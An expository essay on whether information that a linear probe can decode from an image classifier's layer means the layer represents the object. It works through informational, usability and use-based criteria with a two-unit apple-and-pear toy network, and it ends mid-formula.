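# Whether object information that a probe can read from a network layer counts as that layer knowing the object

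## What a layer is, what a probe does, and what is in dispute

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds at each stage of its processing. A researcher takes a network that already sorts photographs into categories, records the numbers that one stage produces for many photographs, and trains a small, separate classifier to name the object from those numbers alone. The small classifier often succeeds, but researchers and philosophers disagree about what this shows. Some think it shows that the stage represents the object, or even "knows" what is in the picture. Others object that the small classifier may identify the object from numbers that the network doesn't use to produce its own answer.

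### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel, and returns a score for every category on its list. It computes these scores in a series of stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for later stages, typically by multiplying them by weights and adding up the results. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give a small example for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. A picture enters as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A convolutional layer slides twelve small filters across it and computes a weighted sum at each position, producing 32 × 32 × 12 numbers. The next layer sets the negative numbers to zero. A pooling layer shrinks the grid to 16 × 16 × 12, and the last layer computes ten scores, each a weighted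 sum of all the numbers in that grid. The category with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores agree with the labels on the training pictures.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. Each unit in the layer produces one number, so together the activations define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, a draft textbook chapter by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, describes a whole network this way. Every image is a point, every layer moves the points, and a well-trained two-category classifier ends with all the points of one category in one place and all those of the other in another.

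Downstream processing is everything in the network after a given layer. The readout is the set of the network's own later weights that turn that layer's activations into an answer. In the CIFAR-10 example, the readout for the pooling layer is the weights of the last layer, while the readout for an earlier layer includes the weights of every layer that follows it.

### Training and testing a linear probe

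A linear probe has the same form as that last layer, but the researcher trains it and it stays outside the network. The researcher first freezes the network, which means that its weights no longer change, then runs a set of labelled images through it and stores the activations of one layer. The probe receives those activations, which form a list of numbers h, and computes

ŷ = softmax(W h + b).

Here W holds one weight per unit for each category, b holds one constant per category, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b so that the correct labels receive high probability. The probe does not change the network, so the network gives the same answers with or without it.

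A probe with many thousands of inputs can memorise its training images, so researchers test it on held-out images, which were not used to fit it. If a linear probe predicts a property of held-out images better than chance, that property is linearly decodable from the layer.

The probe is restricted to a weighted sum so that what it finds is more likely to come from the layer than from the probe. A more elaborate probe would find more, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing structure already in the activations. The survey also notes that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

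### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method its name and much of its popularity. It compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. Alain and Bengio studied three convolutional networks: a small model for MNIST (a set of images of handwritten digits) and two large classifiers of the period for ImageNet (which has a thousand categories), ResNet-50 and Inception v3. For each layer, they fitted a separate probe to predict the same categories the network was trained to predict.

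The probes improved with depth. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input was wrong on 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%. The error fell similarly smoothly in Inception v3. Linear separability, the degree to which a weighted sum can tell the categories apart, thus rose almost without interruption from input to output. Alain and Bengio found this surprising, because training rewards separability only at the last layer.

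This finding is even more surprising given the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If a later layer receives its input only through an earlier one, it cannot contain more information about the picture than the earlier one did. The amount of information about the object therefore cannot have increased with depth, but its form improved. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file as rows of hexadecimal digits. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person see the lion in time to run.

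Their MNIST experiment also shows that a probe can score well without the network having learned anything. When the network's weights were still random, probes on its layers already cut the test error from 8% to 2%. The biggest drop came at the first step that sets negative numbers to zero. Even random weighted sums of the pixels can make digits easier to separate after this step. Later studies therefore often compare a trained network with a random one, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does, to check that a probe's success comes from the layer and not from the probe.

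Probe accuracy does not always rise steadily with depth. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), networks trained on CIFAR-10 built linearly separable activations in their early layers, about the first eight in the 19-layer VGG-19, after which probe accuracy nearly levelled off. In *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues probed a vision transformer, a more recent type of network. They found that the last layers did best when the images resembled the training data, and that middle layers did better as the images departed from it. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues ran a larger study of fifteen vision models and eighteen datasets, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). The final layer did best most often, but intermediate layers clearly beat it on some datasets, such as one of quick line drawings. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues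 point out that Alain and Bengio had looked only at networks trained with labels for a single task. These results do not challenge the basic finding that object categories are linearly decodable from the inner layers of image classifiers, often very accurately.

### A network with two units

A probe's accuracy and a network's accuracy can come apart completely, and a very small example is enough to see how. Suppose a classifier has to tell apples from pears, and that one of its layers has just two units. The first, h1, is +1 when the fruit is an apple and −1 when it is a pear. The second, h2, is +1 when the background is an orchard and −1 when it is a kitchen. In the training images 95% of the apples are in orchards and 95% of the pears are in kitchens. The readout computes its score for "apple" as

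0·h1 + 2·h2,

and the network answers "apple" when the score is positive and "pear" when it is negative. Take 1,000 apples and 1,000 pears for training, and a second set of the same size in which each fruit appears equally often against each background.

| Image | h1 | h2 | Score for "apple" | Network's answer | Answer of a probe on h1 | Number in training set | Number in balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
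| Apple, orchard | +1 | +1 | +2 | apple | apple | 950 | 500 |
| Apple, kitchen | +1 | −1 | −2 | pear | apple | 50 | 500 |
| Pear, orchard | −1 | +1 | +2 | apple | pear | 50 | 500 |
| Pear, kitchen | −1 | −1 | −2 | pear | pear | 950 | 500 |

The probe on h1 is right in every row, so it scores 100% on both sets. The network is right only where the background matches the fruit. It therefore gets 950 + 950 = 1,900 of 2,000 correct in training, or 95%, and 500 + 500 = 1,000 of 2,000 on the balanced set, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

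We can remove h1 by setting it to zero for every image and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Researchers call this kind of removal ablation. The score is then 0·0 + 2·h2, the same as before, so no answer changes. Setting h2 to zero instead makes the score zero for every image, which leaves the network with no basis for any answer. In this network, the fruit's identity is ignored information, meaning that a probe can decode it from the layer but it does not affect the network's answers.

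This example assumes the readout's weights. Training on these two units alone would have favoured h1, because h1 is never wrong. The example doesn't explain how a real network might come to neglect such a unit, though some real classifiers come close to doing so.

The example also shows a limit of held-out testing. If a layer contained only h2, a probe for "apple" on that layer would be right on about 95% of held-out images from the same mix of orchards and kitchens, but on only 50% of the balanced set, because it would be detecting the background. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction between weak decodability, which a probe shows on new data of the same kind, and strong decodability, which requires the same probe to keep working, without retraining, when someone deliberately changes the input features that the property depends on. Unit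 h1 passes both tests, even though the network does not use it.

### Four claims about the same layer

"The layer represents the apple" can mean several things, some of which are true of the two-unit network and some of which are not. In *Use and usability*, a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information a state carries, the format of that information, and the use the system makes of it. Whether the layer knows the apple is a further question.

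The claim that the layer carries the information is statistical. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a layer as encoding a property when the mutual information between them exceeds some positive threshold. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With apples and pears in equal numbers, there is one bit to learn about the fruit, and h1 supplies all of it. But h2 also carries about 0.71 bits about the fruit in the training images, and none in the balanced set. A unit can easily carry some information about a property, and how much it carries depends on which images one considers.

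Calling the information usable is a claim about its format. Baker and colleagues give the retina's output as the classic contrast, because it contains the identity of the object in view but in a form that needs much further processing. The toy network can show the same thing if we replace h1 with the product g = h1·h2 and keep h2. This loses no information, since multiplying g by h2 gives h1 back, but no weighted sum of g and h2 classifies all four kinds of image correctly. In the original layer a weighted sum is enough, and the readout computes a weighted sum, so it could use h1 if one of its weights were changed from 0 to, say, 3.

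To say that the network uses the information is to make a causal claim, which is false here. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines a classifier as using a property if setting that property to different values changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. When a pear replaces the apple on a kitchen table, h1 flips from +1 to −1, but the network still answers "pear", as it did before. The paper states as a formal proposition that decodability does not imply use, and the two-unit network is an example. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the activations of real networks can also include "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

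Saying that the layer knows what an apple is makes a much stronger claim than any of this. Unit h1 perfectly indicates whether an apple is present, but that is not obviously the same as knowing what an apple is. Baker and colleagues observe that philosophical accounts of knowledge generally require more than a true and relevant representation. How the representation came about also matters, for instance whether it is justified.

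People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about which of these facts makes it correct to say that the layer represents the fruit. The informational criterion requires only that the fruit's identity can be read from the activations, so the layer represents the fruit whatever the readout does. The usability criterion also requires that the information be in a format that downstream processing could use. The layer meets this criterion too, though the version with g and h2 would fail it if downstream processing could compute only weighted sums. The use criterion requires that downstream processing rely on the information, so by this criterion the layer represents the background and not the fruit.

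Baker and colleagues find the informational sense of "representation" fairly common in machine learning, treat linear decoding as a typical case of the usability sense, and note that some philosophers reserve the word for states that a system uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) firmly distinguish decodable information from used information, yet they call the decodable kind "represented" and treat use as a separate question. So part of the disagreement is about a word, but the word tends to create expectations. Someone who hears that a layer represents apples, and has seen only the probe's perfect score, will probably expect the network to recognise an apple in a kitchen, but the network gets every apple in a kitchen wrong.

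## Representing as carrying readable information

Under the informational criterion, a layer carries information about an object whether or not the rest of the network uses it, just as a fuel gauge carries information about the tank whether or not the driver looks at it. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the underlying idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981).

### Dretske's account of information

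Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines a signal r as carrying the information that s is F if the probability that s is F, given r, is 1, and would be less than 1 without r. The full definition also allows for what the receiver already knows. In the two-unit network described earlier, the value h1 = +1 makes it certain that the fruit is an apple, so it carries that information. The value h2 = +1, for an orchard background, makes an apple only 95% likely in the training images, so it does not carry the information that the fruit is an apple.

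Dretske set the bar at 1 partly because he wanted information to be something that can yield knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, it is reasonable to bet on red, but nobody yet knows that the ball is red. A lower bar also causes trouble in chains, such as the layers of a network. If C makes B 91% likely, and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A less than 90% likely. With a bar of 90%, the information would then be lost between the two ends even though every link had carried it.

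Dretske's requirement of probability 1 is too strict for real networks, because no layer can make the object certain from a blurred photograph that could show either a lemon or a lime. Dretske replies to such worries that we calculate probabilities against a background we take as fixed, and so ignore the possibility that the spring in a voltmeter has broken. But blurred and half-hidden objects are ordinary in photograph collections, so it would be odd to exclude them as malfunctions. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one that ruined Dretske's general plan. Researchers who probe networks side with Suppes in practice, since they measure information by degree.

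Dretske's account also requires that the signal depend lawfully on its source. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about an equally warm room across town, because its reading would have been the same had the other room been cold. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, show how to avoid a related error, using an imagined experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones don't, a neural response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. To separate the two, an experimenter can hold colour fixed and check whether the response still distinguishes ripe apples from unripe ones. In the training images of the two-unit network, knowing the background leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the fruit, and unit h1 removes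 all of it while h2 removes none.

For Dretske, information exists "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact or knows how to extract it". He was willing to call the information about a daisy in someone's sensory experience a representation of the daisy, even if that person couldn't tell a daisy from any other flower. The strongest version of the informational criterion keeps this objectivity and also requires lawful dependence. Under this version, a layer represents the object if its activations depend lawfully on the object's identity and provide more information about it than the background and other correlated features would.

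### Why no layer carries more than the pixels

Let Y be the object's category and h the activations of a layer. The uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the layer is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which comes to 9.97 bits for a thousand equally common categories. H(Y|h) is the average uncertainty that remains once h is known. The mutual information is the difference:

I(Y;h) = H(Y) − H(Y|h).

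Estimating this quantity directly is hard when h has thousands of dimensions, but a probe gives a lower bound on it. Pohl and colleagues explain that a decoder's average logarithmic loss on held-out data (the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct answer) estimates H(Y|h) if the decoder is optimal and overestimates it otherwise. A probe with a loss of 4 bits on the thousand categories therefore indicates that the layer carries at least 5.97 bits about the object.

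The data processing inequality, which made Alain and Bengio's result surprising, can now be written as a formula. If an image X produces activations h₁ in one layer, and the next layer computes h₂ from h₁ alone, then

I(Y;h₂) ≤ I(Y;h₁) ≤ I(Y;X).

Anyone who has h₁ can compute h₂, so having both gives them no more information about Y than having h₁ alone. Having both also gives them at least as much information about Y as having h₂ alone. So h₁ carries at least as much information about Y as h₂ does, and by the same argument, X carries at least as much as h₁.

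No layer therefore carries more information about the object than the pixels do. If a late layer represents a lion because it carries enough information about the lion, then every earlier layer that information passed through also represents the lion, as does the image file. This criterion can rule out a layer that has lost the information, but it can't identify the layer at which a network begins to represent lions, which is usually what people want to know when they probe a network.

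The inequality applies to whole layers, but a single unit can carry more information about the object than any earlier unit because it combines many of them. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured what individual units carry in VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. They recorded 250 randomly chosen units in each convolutional layer while the network processed 1,500 photographs. Information about brightness fell steadily with depth. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer and information about the orientation of edges in the fifth, after which both fell below their levels in a network with random weights. Information about object identity rose sharply in the late layers. Training had therefore led the network to discard in later layers much of the image information it had extracted in earlier ones, while the object's identity became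 easier to find.

Dretske thought that discarding information was essential to recognition. He wrote that a computer that only passed along what it received would be "merely a sophisticated transducer", because it would not respond to what different pictures of the same thing have in common. By this standard, a late layer differs from the pixels if it has discarded information. Most researchers who use probes instead compare the two by how easily the information can be extracted.

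### Information in an accessible format

The numeral 1001 and the expression 7 × 11 × 13 represent the same number, but the expression displays its prime factors, while a reader has to work them out from the numeral. Kirsh (1990) addressed this kind of difference in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*. One might call information explicit when a distinct part of a structure stands for it, or when a system can access it quickly. Kirsh favoured the second approach and proposed that a system must be able to recover explicit information in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. A graded notion suits neural networks well, because we can count how many further layers it would take to extract a piece of information.

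The standard account of accessible format in vision science comes from James DiCarlo and David Cox, who in 2007 described object recognition as untangling. As an object turns, moves closer or passes into shadow, the activations it produces trace out a curved surface in activation space. Near the input, the surfaces for two different objects are tangled together like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each stage of processing flattens the surfaces a little and moves them apart, until a flat boundary, the kind a linear probe looks for, can separate them.

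Neuroscientists often call information in a population of neurons explicit when a linear decoder can read it, because a single downstream neuron with enough connections to the population could then read it directly (*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, 2018). A layer can make one property explicit but not another. For example, the retina's output contains an object's identity in a form that a linear decoder cannot read well, but *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population* (2014) reports that a linear decoder could read a moving object's position from retinal cells.

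The usability criterion includes this requirement. Under the usual linear test, the pixels of a photograph don't meet it for most object categories, but the late layers of a good classifier do.

### Usable information and how it can grow

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formally defines accessible information relative to a reader. Its opening example is an encrypted message intercepted from an opponent. The message has high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it.

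The reader may choose from a set V of prediction rules. Each rule f takes either an observation x or no observation at all, written ∅, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that the rules in V can reach when they have the observation, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information, also called V-information, is the improvement:

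I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

For a linear probe, V contains every choice of the weights W and the constants b. Without the activations, the best probe predicts each category with a probability equal to its frequency, so the first term is H(Y). The second term is the loss of the best linear probe. V-information can't be negative, because a probe can always ignore the activations by setting W to zero. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information.

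With a restricted V, usable information can rise from one layer to the next. An unrestricted reader of h₁ can make any prediction that a reader of h₂ can, by computing h₂ and then applying the same rule. A linear reader of h₁ can't do this if the step from h₁ to h₂ is nonlinear, because that step followed by a weighted sum is not itself a weighted sum. A linear reader of h₂ can use the result of that step directly. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general and notes that this rise doesn't violate the data processing inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use.

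The scrambled version of the two-unit layer shows this in numbers. It holds g = h1·h2 together with h2. Suppose the next layer adds the two, and has one unit that keeps the sum when it is positive and another that keeps its size when it is negative:

u1 = max(0, g + h2) and u2 = max(0, −g − h2).

| Image | g | h2 | u1 | u2 | u1 + u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, orchard | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
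| Apple, kitchen | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pear, orchard | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pear, kitchen | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all four kinds of image are equally common, the best linear probe on g and h2 does no better than a coin toss, so the first layer has 0 bits of linearly usable information about the fruit. A linear probe on the second layer can identify the fruit every time by checking whether u1 + u2 is greater than 1, so that layer has 1 bit of linearly usable information. Both layers have 1 bit of mutual information with the fruit. But the second layer no longer distinguishes a pear in an orchard from a pear in a kitchen, so its total information about the image is 1.5 bits, down from 2 in the first layer.

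This account fits Alain and Bengio's finding that probes improved with depth even though the total information could not increase. Usable information can also fall. A layer that turned h1 and h2 back into g and h2 would reduce it from 1 bit to 0. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about it but little usable information.

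### Why linear readers?

V-information depends on V, so researchers have to choose which decoders to allow. The usual defence of linear decoders is that they resemble the next stage of the system. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) describes a linear decoder as a simplified neural circuit, in which the firing rate of one readout neuron is a weighted sum of the activity of many others. Linear decoders also generally need less data than more complex ones. A simple decoder's success is also evidence about how the information is formatted, whereas a very flexible decoder could succeed with almost any format.

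Baker and colleagues point out that the linear restriction may be too strict, because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, and also too loose, because each real neuron connects to only some of the others. In the preprint of *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), Pohl and colleagues grant that linear codes are easy to read but argue that researchers have to discover empirically how complex a neural code is.

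For an artificial network we know the later stages exactly, so the defence is easier to check. It holds well at the end of a classifier, where the readout computes one weighted sum per category. It is weaker for earlier layers. A probe on an early convolutional layer can give a separate weight to every position in the image, while each filter in the next convolutional layer covers only a small patch at a time and applies the same weights everywhere. The probe may therefore use a weighted sum that the next layer could not compute. However, all the later layers together include many nonlinear steps, and can extract information that no linear probe would find.

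If V includes everything the later layers could compute, the original problem returns. A trained classifier can compute categories from pixels, so the pixels are already in a format it can use. Baker and colleagues make the same point about the eye. A person's brain can decode objects from retinal signals, so by this standard the retina represents objects for that person. They compare this to an encrypted file, which anyone with the key can read.

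The usability criterion therefore cannot be applied until someone specifies the reader. The claim that a layer represents lions in a usable format is incomplete. Specifying that one weighted sum can read the format makes the claim definite and distinguishes late layers from pixels. Many useful properties depend on a reader in this way (a book is readable only to someone who knows the language), so the criterion can still be useful, but two researchers with different probes can disagree about a layer without either having made a mistake.

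### How much a linear probe can fit by chance

A linear reader may seem too simple to invent structure that isn't in the layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is wrong. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of ways in which a flat boundary through the origin can divide N points into two groups. If the points lie in d dimensions and are in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent, the number is

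C(N, d) = 2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1) ],

where each term in the square brackets is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose that many items from N − 1. There are 2^N ways to label the points in all. When N is at most d, the formula gives 2^N, so a linear boundary exists for every possible labelling. When N = 2d, the bracket contains exactly half of the binomial coefficients for 2d − 1, and by symmetry they add up to half the total. Exactly half of all labellings are then separable. A probe's constant term b acts as one extra dimension.

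The four kinds of fruit picture give N = 4, and two units plus a constant give d = 3, so C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A linear probe can therefore produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings of the four points. The two it can't produce are the one that separates apples from pears in the layer with g and h2, and the same labelling with the names swapped.

If a layer has 4,096 units, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of 4,000 images without error, provided their activations are in general position, because there are fewer images than dimensions. A researcher could toss a coin for each image, label it "lion" for heads and "not lion" for tails, and find a probe that is right on all 4,000. The probe's success would not depend on what the network had learned in training. With 8,192 images, a perfect probe would exist for about half of all coin-toss labellings, and with 12,288 it would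 exist for fewer than one in 10^300.

Perfect accuracy on the training images is no evidence that the layer carries object categories in an accessible format. Testing the probe on images held out from training addresses this problem. If the labels came from coin tosses, the labels of new images have no connection with their activations, and the probe will get about 500 of 1,000 new images right, rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. If a probe trained on real lion labels gets 900 right, the activations are related to the category.

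Random-label controls check the testing procedure. The researcher shuffles the labels, trains the same kind of probe on them, and runs the same held-out test. If the probe still scores well above chance, the procedure is flawed, perhaps because near-identical photographs appear in both the training set and the test set. A stricter control is important when the same object appears in many images. Suppose the 4,000 images show 200 individual cups and shoes, with 20 pictures of each, and the researcher holds out a few pictures of every object. The control gives each object a random label that applies to all its pictures. A probe that does well on this control can learn arbitrary facts about individual objects, so its success in telling cups from shoes may come from memorising 200 items. The gap between its scores on the real and random labels is therefore better evidence of a category in the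 layer than the real-label score alone. Testing the probe on cups and shoes it has never seen provides stronger evidence than either.

These controls have a mathematical link to V-information. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an estimate of V-information from a finite sample can be from the true value. The limit depends on the sample size and on the Rademacher complexity of the set of rules V, which measures how well the rules can match random labels. Estimates with a very flexible V need more data because it can match random labels well, while a very simple V gives stable estimates but may miss the relationship between the activations and the object.

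Held-out tests and random-label controls don't show whether the network uses the information, because they involve only the images, the labels and one layer's activations. Suppose a second network has the same layer as the original two-unit network but computes its score as 3·h1 + 2·h2, and so always answers by the fruit. Every probe result for that layer would be the same in both networks, whatever controls the researcher added, because the networks differ only in weights that the probe doesn't use. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner makes the related point that a person's visual system contains much information that never becomes explicit knowledge for that person.

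### What the criterion can predict

For many purposes the difference between those two networks doesn't matter. Someone who wants to build on a network needs to know what information is available in its layers, and anyone can measure that using the usability criterion. The measurement requires a set of labelled images, a stated kind of reader and a held-out test, but no theory of what the network is for.

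A layer can also meet this criterion by carrying information that is irrelevant to the task the network was trained on. Baker and colleagues cite work on convolutional networks trained only to name object categories. A linear probe could read an object's pose, the way it was turned, from the intermediate layers but not from the input or the output. Although the networks' task did not depend on pose, an engineer who wanted a pose detector could use this result to decide where to attach one.

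The prediction about a new readout follows almost directly from the test, since a successful linear probe is already a new readout. In the two-unit network, changing just one readout weight made the answers follow the fruit. Engineers rely on this when they adapt a network trained for one purpose to another. As Baker and colleagues note, such adaptation requires only that the original network contain the right information in a usable format, even if it never used it.

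Brain–computer interfaces, which read neural activity to control a device such as a robotic arm, are a harder case. Their designers also start from signals that a linear decoder can read, including signals that drive no muscle. But Baker and colleagues report research on rhesus macaques suggesting that the patterns an animal can use to control such a device are largely those already well established in its brain. They suspect that these patterns are established because they already have effects there. If so, what a new readout could do may depend partly on what the brain already uses.

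## Representing as being used by later processing

To explain why a network gave a particular answer, we need to know which information it relied on, and we cannot learn that from a probe. Under the use criterion, a layer represents an object only if later processing relies on the layer's information about it. Philosophers developed this idea long before today's neural networks, to explain how a physical state inside an animal can be about something outside it. Some neuroscientists now use "represent" in much the same way.

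### Consumers, recruitment and learned tasks

The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave an influential version of this view in 1984, which distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer, the system that responds to it. Suppose that some monkeys climb a tree whenever they hear a certain call. Climbing saves them when a leopard is near and wastes their energy otherwise. According to *Teleosemantics* (2016), the consumers' behaviour determines what the call means. It means that a leopard is near, because that is when climbing helps the monkeys survive. The call keeps this meaning even if shadows often set it off. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* adds the condition that producer and consumer must have evolved together. A noise that no animal responds to has no content of this kind, however well it correlates with leopards.

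Dretske reached a related view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). His earlier account held that a signal carries information whether or not anyone uses it. In the later book, he held that a state which merely indicates something does not yet represent it, because a state that occurs only when an apple is present cannot be wrong about the apple. An indicator becomes a representation when a system recruits it to cause some output because of what it indicates. The designer does this in a thermostat, and learning can do it in an animal. For example, an internal state that indicates food comes to cause a certain movement because that movement is rewarded when food is there. The state then has the function of indicating food, and it can fail at that function.

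Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, in a trained network, the activations for one image trigger the answer, and the training history explains why the readout weights those activations as it does. *Indication and adaptation* (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

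The choice between these theories can change what a unit in the two-unit network represents. Suppose that training gave the background unit h2 its weight of 2 because orchards usually came with apples. When h2 is active, the picture is certain to show an orchard but only 95% likely to show an apple, so on Dretske's view its function is presumably to indicate orchards. On Millikan's view, what h2 represents depends on the response it produces. The answer "apple" is right when the picture shows an apple, so h2 would mean "apple" and would misrepresent every apple in a kitchen. Baker and colleagues describe a similar dispute about frogs. A region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the strike at prey, and after decades of research people still disagree about whether its activity means "frog food" or "small moving object". The use criterion identifies h2, and not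 h1, as the unit that represents something, but it does not settle what h2 represents.

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018) allows more kinds of history. As Harding (2023) summarises it in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains the advantage through Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a human that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. If content requires an evolutionary past, the copy's brain states are about nothing, although it behaves like anyone else. On Shea's account, those states have no content at first but can acquire it as the copy interacts with its surroundings and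 learns from the results. Networks have no evolutionary past either, but training can give their states content in the same way. A network with random weights therefore represents nothing on this account, even though Alain and Bengio's probes could read digits from one.

In neuroscience, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) put more weight on present use. They argue in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* that calling activity a representation implies that downstream neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour, which experimenters can test by manipulating the activity. They add that researchers who call linearly decodable information an "explicit representation" tacitly assume that downstream neurons use it. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* explains that a decoder cannot justify this assumption because it usually maps activity back to the stimulus,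 whereas the brain's next stage carries the activity forward, towards an action.

### Why require use?

Representations are supposed to explain behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and past many obstacles. A purely physical account would give a different explanation for each route. If the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers all of them. But the representation can explain the behaviour only if it affects what the squirrel does. In Harding's terms, the claim that a system represents a property should support the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task without that representation. No such counterfactual holds for h1 in the two-unit network.

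Without a requirement of use, representations would be everywhere. Baker and colleagues note that on a purely informational view, a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver's behaviour has nothing to do with ink, so for the driver the map represents only the streets. Someone could keep the informational criterion and accept that representations are this common, but calling something a representation would then explain very little about any particular system.

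Error provides another argument for use-based theories. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes reaches left for a cup on the right. Baker and colleagues observe that this person's visual system carries as much information about where the cup is as that of someone without the glasses, so measuring information cannot show which of them is mistaken. Landau and Keren discuss a related puzzle, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If horses in bad light set off the same internal state as dogs, the state correlates best with "dog, or horse in bad light", and if that is what it means, it is never wrong. To say that the state means "dog" and that the horse caused an error, we need something besides the correlation. Use-based theories appeal to what the state is for.

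### Harding's conditions and tests

Harding turned these philosophical ideas into tests for language models, but the tests apply to any network that can be split at a layer. The layers up to that point turn an input into activations h, and the rest turn h into an output. The tests also need a property Z, such as the object in the picture, and a task, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The layer represents Z if it carries information about Z, the network uses that information to perform the task, and the layer could in principle misrepresent Z. Harding presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

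The information condition needs only a successful probe, one whose average loss on held-out inputs falls below a chosen threshold.

Testing for use means removing the information and seeing whether the output gets worse. Harding first has to define "removing", because one set of activations is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. Harding's measure is the certainty of a probe g, given by the entropy H(g(h)) of the probabilities it predicts. With two categories, a probe that is completely sure has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that predicts 50% for each has an entropy of 1 bit. We do not know how downstream processing itself decodes the fruit, so probes have to stand in for it. Let G be the set of successful probes that could plausibly resemble what downstream processing does. If everything after the layer is linear, for instance, G contains only linear probes. An intervention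 a, which changes h into a(h), counts as removing information about Z if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every g in G.

The intervention must also leave other properties alone. For every other property Y, each plausible probe g_Y should make nearly the same predictions before and after:

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If an intervention that satisfies both conditions makes the output worse, the network was using the information on that input.

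In the original two-unit network, setting h1 to zero raises the entropy of the fruit probe from 0 to 1 bit and does not affect a background probe on h2. This changes no answer, so by Harding's test the network was not using the fruit information. In the second network, which computes 3·h1 + 2·h2, setting h1 to zero lowers the score for an apple in a kitchen from +1 to −2 and changes the answer from "apple" to "pear".

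The misrepresentation test replaces information instead of removing it. We change the activations so that every probe in G moves closer to the true label p:

D_KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D_KL(p ‖ g(h)),

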